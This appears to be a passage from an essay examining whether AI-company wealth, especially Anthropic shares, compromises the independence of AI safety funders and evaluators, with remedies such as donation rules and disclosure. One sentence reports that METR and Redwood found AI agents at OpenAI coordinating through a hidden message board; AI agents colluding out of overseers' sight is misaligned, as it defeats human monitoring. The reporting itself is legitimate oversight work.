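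Donations can also improve a company's reputation, whatever they fund. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) compares some philanthropy to gas companies advertising their work with conservationists, and warns that even honest attempts to do good can be problematic. A company whose employees pay for safety research looks responsible, and may face less pressure to accept rules it dislikes.

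Employees may favour these groups for reasons other than their shares, which weakens the argument. People who think it is wrong to build advanced AI rarely apply to Anthropic, so the 90 employees in the example might have favoured the testers before they owned any shares. Their money would then amplify an opinion that hiring had already selected for. The campaigners would be just as short of funds, but making donors sell their shares would not help them. It also would not answer Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI, since people can hold that view without owning shares.

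Employees may also disagree more than the example implies. Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody could predict its future size, because Anthropic's donors were a collection of individuals. But these donors share an employer, many friends and often the same advisers, so their gifts could still be similar.

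### The case for working inside the companies

Although Carlsmith is a new employee of Anthropic, he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and writes that a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence with present knowledge.

He joined anyway because he thinks companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, or can't do as well. They can study their most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for competitors and strengthen calls for regulation. He feels worse about AI development when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

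He also thinks a job can be worth doing at an organisation that does more harm than good. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model may reduce risk even if the company should never have built it. An engineer who makes the same model more powerful would find this defence harder to use.

Some people think those who fear AI should focus on slowing it down, and that they could do this better from outside the AI companies. Carlsmith supports a slowdown but points out that it mostly buys time for safety research, so someone has to do the research. He is less comfortable with how many safety researchers already work at Anthropic. He accepts that this concentration could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and that he is adding to it.

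Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there. He may write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing as he wants to. The agreement is useful, but he recognises that friendships, confidential information and lack of time can also keep an employee quiet.

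One reader replied that the post sounded like a full justification for turning the job down, and that he could do more by lobbying for an international treaty. Another thought he had weighed the same objections differently. His candour when he joined is good evidence that the company tolerates strong disagreement about risk from someone it wants to hire. Public criticism of a specific Anthropic decision after he had worked there for a few years would be better evidence.

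80,000 Hours also distinguishes between the job and the employer. Its guide to working at leading AI companies describes the choice as difficult, since safety and security jobs there can be very useful and offer excellent experience, but some jobs, especially those that mainly make models more capable, could do substantial harm. In July 2024 a forum post urged it to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. The manager of the job board replied that the staff had lost confidence in OpenAI and now listed only its safety and information security jobs. He added that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

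This policy makes sense if the people who take those jobs can influence decisions. Critics can still object that a company benefits from a respected safety team even when its leaders ignore the team's advice. 80,000 Hours could examine this by asking people, a year or two after placing them, to name a decision their team changed.

### Testing the claim

In spring 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made predictions, checkable within five years, about what would happen if donors were selecting agreeable research. Money from Anthropic shares would supply over 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. Groups that had called for binding limits on advanced AI would grow more slowly than the field. METR, which refuses money from AI companies, would probably grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The critic would admit being wrong if more than half the money came from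 outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

If the prediction about the 40% share came true, it would show only that donors could distort research, not that they had done so. By the estimates above, the OpenAI Foundation may provide about 14% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 ($250 million of $1.78 billion). Outsiders can't calculate a similar figure for Anthropic's employees.

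Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be stronger evidence, but it could have other causes. Such groups often lobby, and American law restricts how private foundations can support lobbying. A grantmaker might also reject a campaign because it is badly run or likely to provoke a backlash. Researchers would need to compare groups of similar size, age and legal form, preferably using assessors who did not know which donors had considered each group.

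A better test would follow the same donors before and after they acquired shares. If Moskovitz's investment affected Open Philanthropy's decisions, groups opposed to Anthropic's strategy should have had less success getting grants after early 2021 than comparable groups that didn't threaten it. The researchers would also need the rejected applications, because a list of grants can't show how often equally good critics were turned down.

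The public evidence contradicts the simplest version of the claim, that investors refuse to fund anyone who threatens the value of their shares. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with him as its main donor, recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025. On the day of the flotation, Moskovitz told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Few early investors say such things while the company is selling shares, but he and Tuna had already given up any personal profit from their stake.

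Anthropic's political spending also complicates the accusation. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given another $401,250 to the campaigns of four such politicians. But a company can support rules it expects to tolerate and still oppose a halt to AI development, so critics need not see these gifts as a concession.

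The investigation at OpenAI offers similarly limited reassurance. METR and Redwood described how the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, which must have been unwelcome publicity for OpenAI. But Redwood's main donors had been early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A highly critical report on Anthropic by a group that relied on Anthropic's employees would be a much better sign of independence.

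Much of the evidence that could show whether these ties affect judgement is private, including some of Coefficient Giving's grants and the reports of Longview's private funds. Charities that run donor-advised funds disclose the grants they pay, but usually not which donor recommended each one. An evaluator could therefore receive millions of dollars from Anthropic's employees without the public being able to work out the total.

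### Possible remedies

Some organisations limit whose money they take. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from companies that develop advanced AI and currently none from their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In early 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published rules about donations from employees of leading AI companies.

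Rules like Longview's cover only companies and their leaders, not other employees. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares, so an organisation that accepts such a gift must decide whether the company's match counts as corporate money.

If AI wealth comes to dominate the field's funding, the evaluators that are strictest about refusing it could end up smaller than their less careful competitors. Donors without AI shares could do the most good by giving to these strict evaluators first. Governments could help too, although Berger told Smith that public AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, would like accountability for the whole industry, because a company with higher standards still has to compete with companies that have lower ones.

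In October 2025 Coefficient Giving publicly appealed for more funders of AI safety, acknowledging its large share of the field and asking others to correct its blind spots. New donors can do this only if they make some funding choices themselves. If Anthropic employees all gave through Coefficient Giving, they would add money but no independent judgement. Even if they chose grants separately, they would all have less to give if Anthropic's shares fell. They could reduce that risk by selling their shares once the restrictions end and investing the money elsewhere until they make grants.

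An unconditional gift gives the recipient some protection, because the donor can't demand the money back after a hostile report. But the recipient may still worry about next year's gift. Paying for five years upfront would let an evaluator publish several unwelcome findings before it had to ask for more.

Employees can also give up shares. Readers of Carlsmith's post disagreed about whether he should accept any. One thought he might later hold a position where people needed to see that he had no financial interest. Another argued that a warning is more convincing when it could cost the speaker money, but conceded that outsiders would more easily trust someone without shares. Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value. This is a weaker safeguard than giving up the shares because nobody else can check it.

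Anthropic applies a stricter rule to the trustees who select members of its board, barring these trustees from having a financial stake in the company. Donations can also create a conflict of interest. When Robinson was a trustee, he also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had received tens of millions of dollars on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's main donors had been early investors in Anthropic. A full declaration of interests would have to include an organisation's donors as well as its leader's investments.

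Coefficient Giving could extend its conflict-of-interest rules to anyone discussing a job with a company that a grant might affect. Moskovitz and Tuna could name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic shares and disclose whether it funds groups that evaluate the company. Neither step would require revealing a confidential grant or details of anyone's private life.
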